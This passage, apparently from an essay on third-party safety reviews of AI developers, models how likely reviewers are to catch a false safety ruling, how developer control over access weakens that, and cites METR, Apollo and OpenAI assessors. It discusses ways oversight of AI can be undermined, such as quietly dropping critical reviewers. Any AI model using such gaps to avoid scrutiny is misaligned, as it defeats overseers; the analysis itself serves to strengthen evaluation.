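The terms of a review affect d. A reviewer who sees only the documents and staff the developer picked is less likely to notice a problem. One who depends on the developer for future access may notice a problem but play it down. If half of the reviewers who notice a false ruling write an agreeing report anyway, d falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The developer may also be able to drop a critical reviewer quietly and try another. With two independent reviewers, each of whom would refuse to endorse a false ruling 60% of the time, d is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, because both would have to refuse. The chance that the model is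 over is then 12%.

Nobody has measured d for AI reviews, but it could be done. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including simulated cases in evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are tests. If evaluators caught 12 of 20 planted faults and were free to report them, d would be about 0.6 for faults of that kind.

Until someone does this, a reviewer's past disagreements are the best guide to how far its agreement can be trusted. METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, objected to how the company had counted its staff survey, and later estimated a larger acceleration of Anthropic's research than the company's statements had suggested. METR's agreement with Anthropic should therefore count as some evidence. OpenAI's embedded assessments have no such record yet. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it could not see, which will at least help readers judge how much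 to trust its agreement.

An aggregator should also check what each reviewer agreed to assess. OpenAI's assessors are studying different questions, so four favourable reports would not count as four separate findings that its models are safe. If one assessor finds the alignment tests sound and another finds the monitoring adequate, each conclusion rests on a single review.

A critical finding deserves more weight than a favourable one from the same review, because the developer's control over access and publication makes critical findings less likely to appear. The reviewers' own interests could have the opposite effect, since alarming results may bring them attention and funding. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also forbid paying reviewers more for finding more failures.
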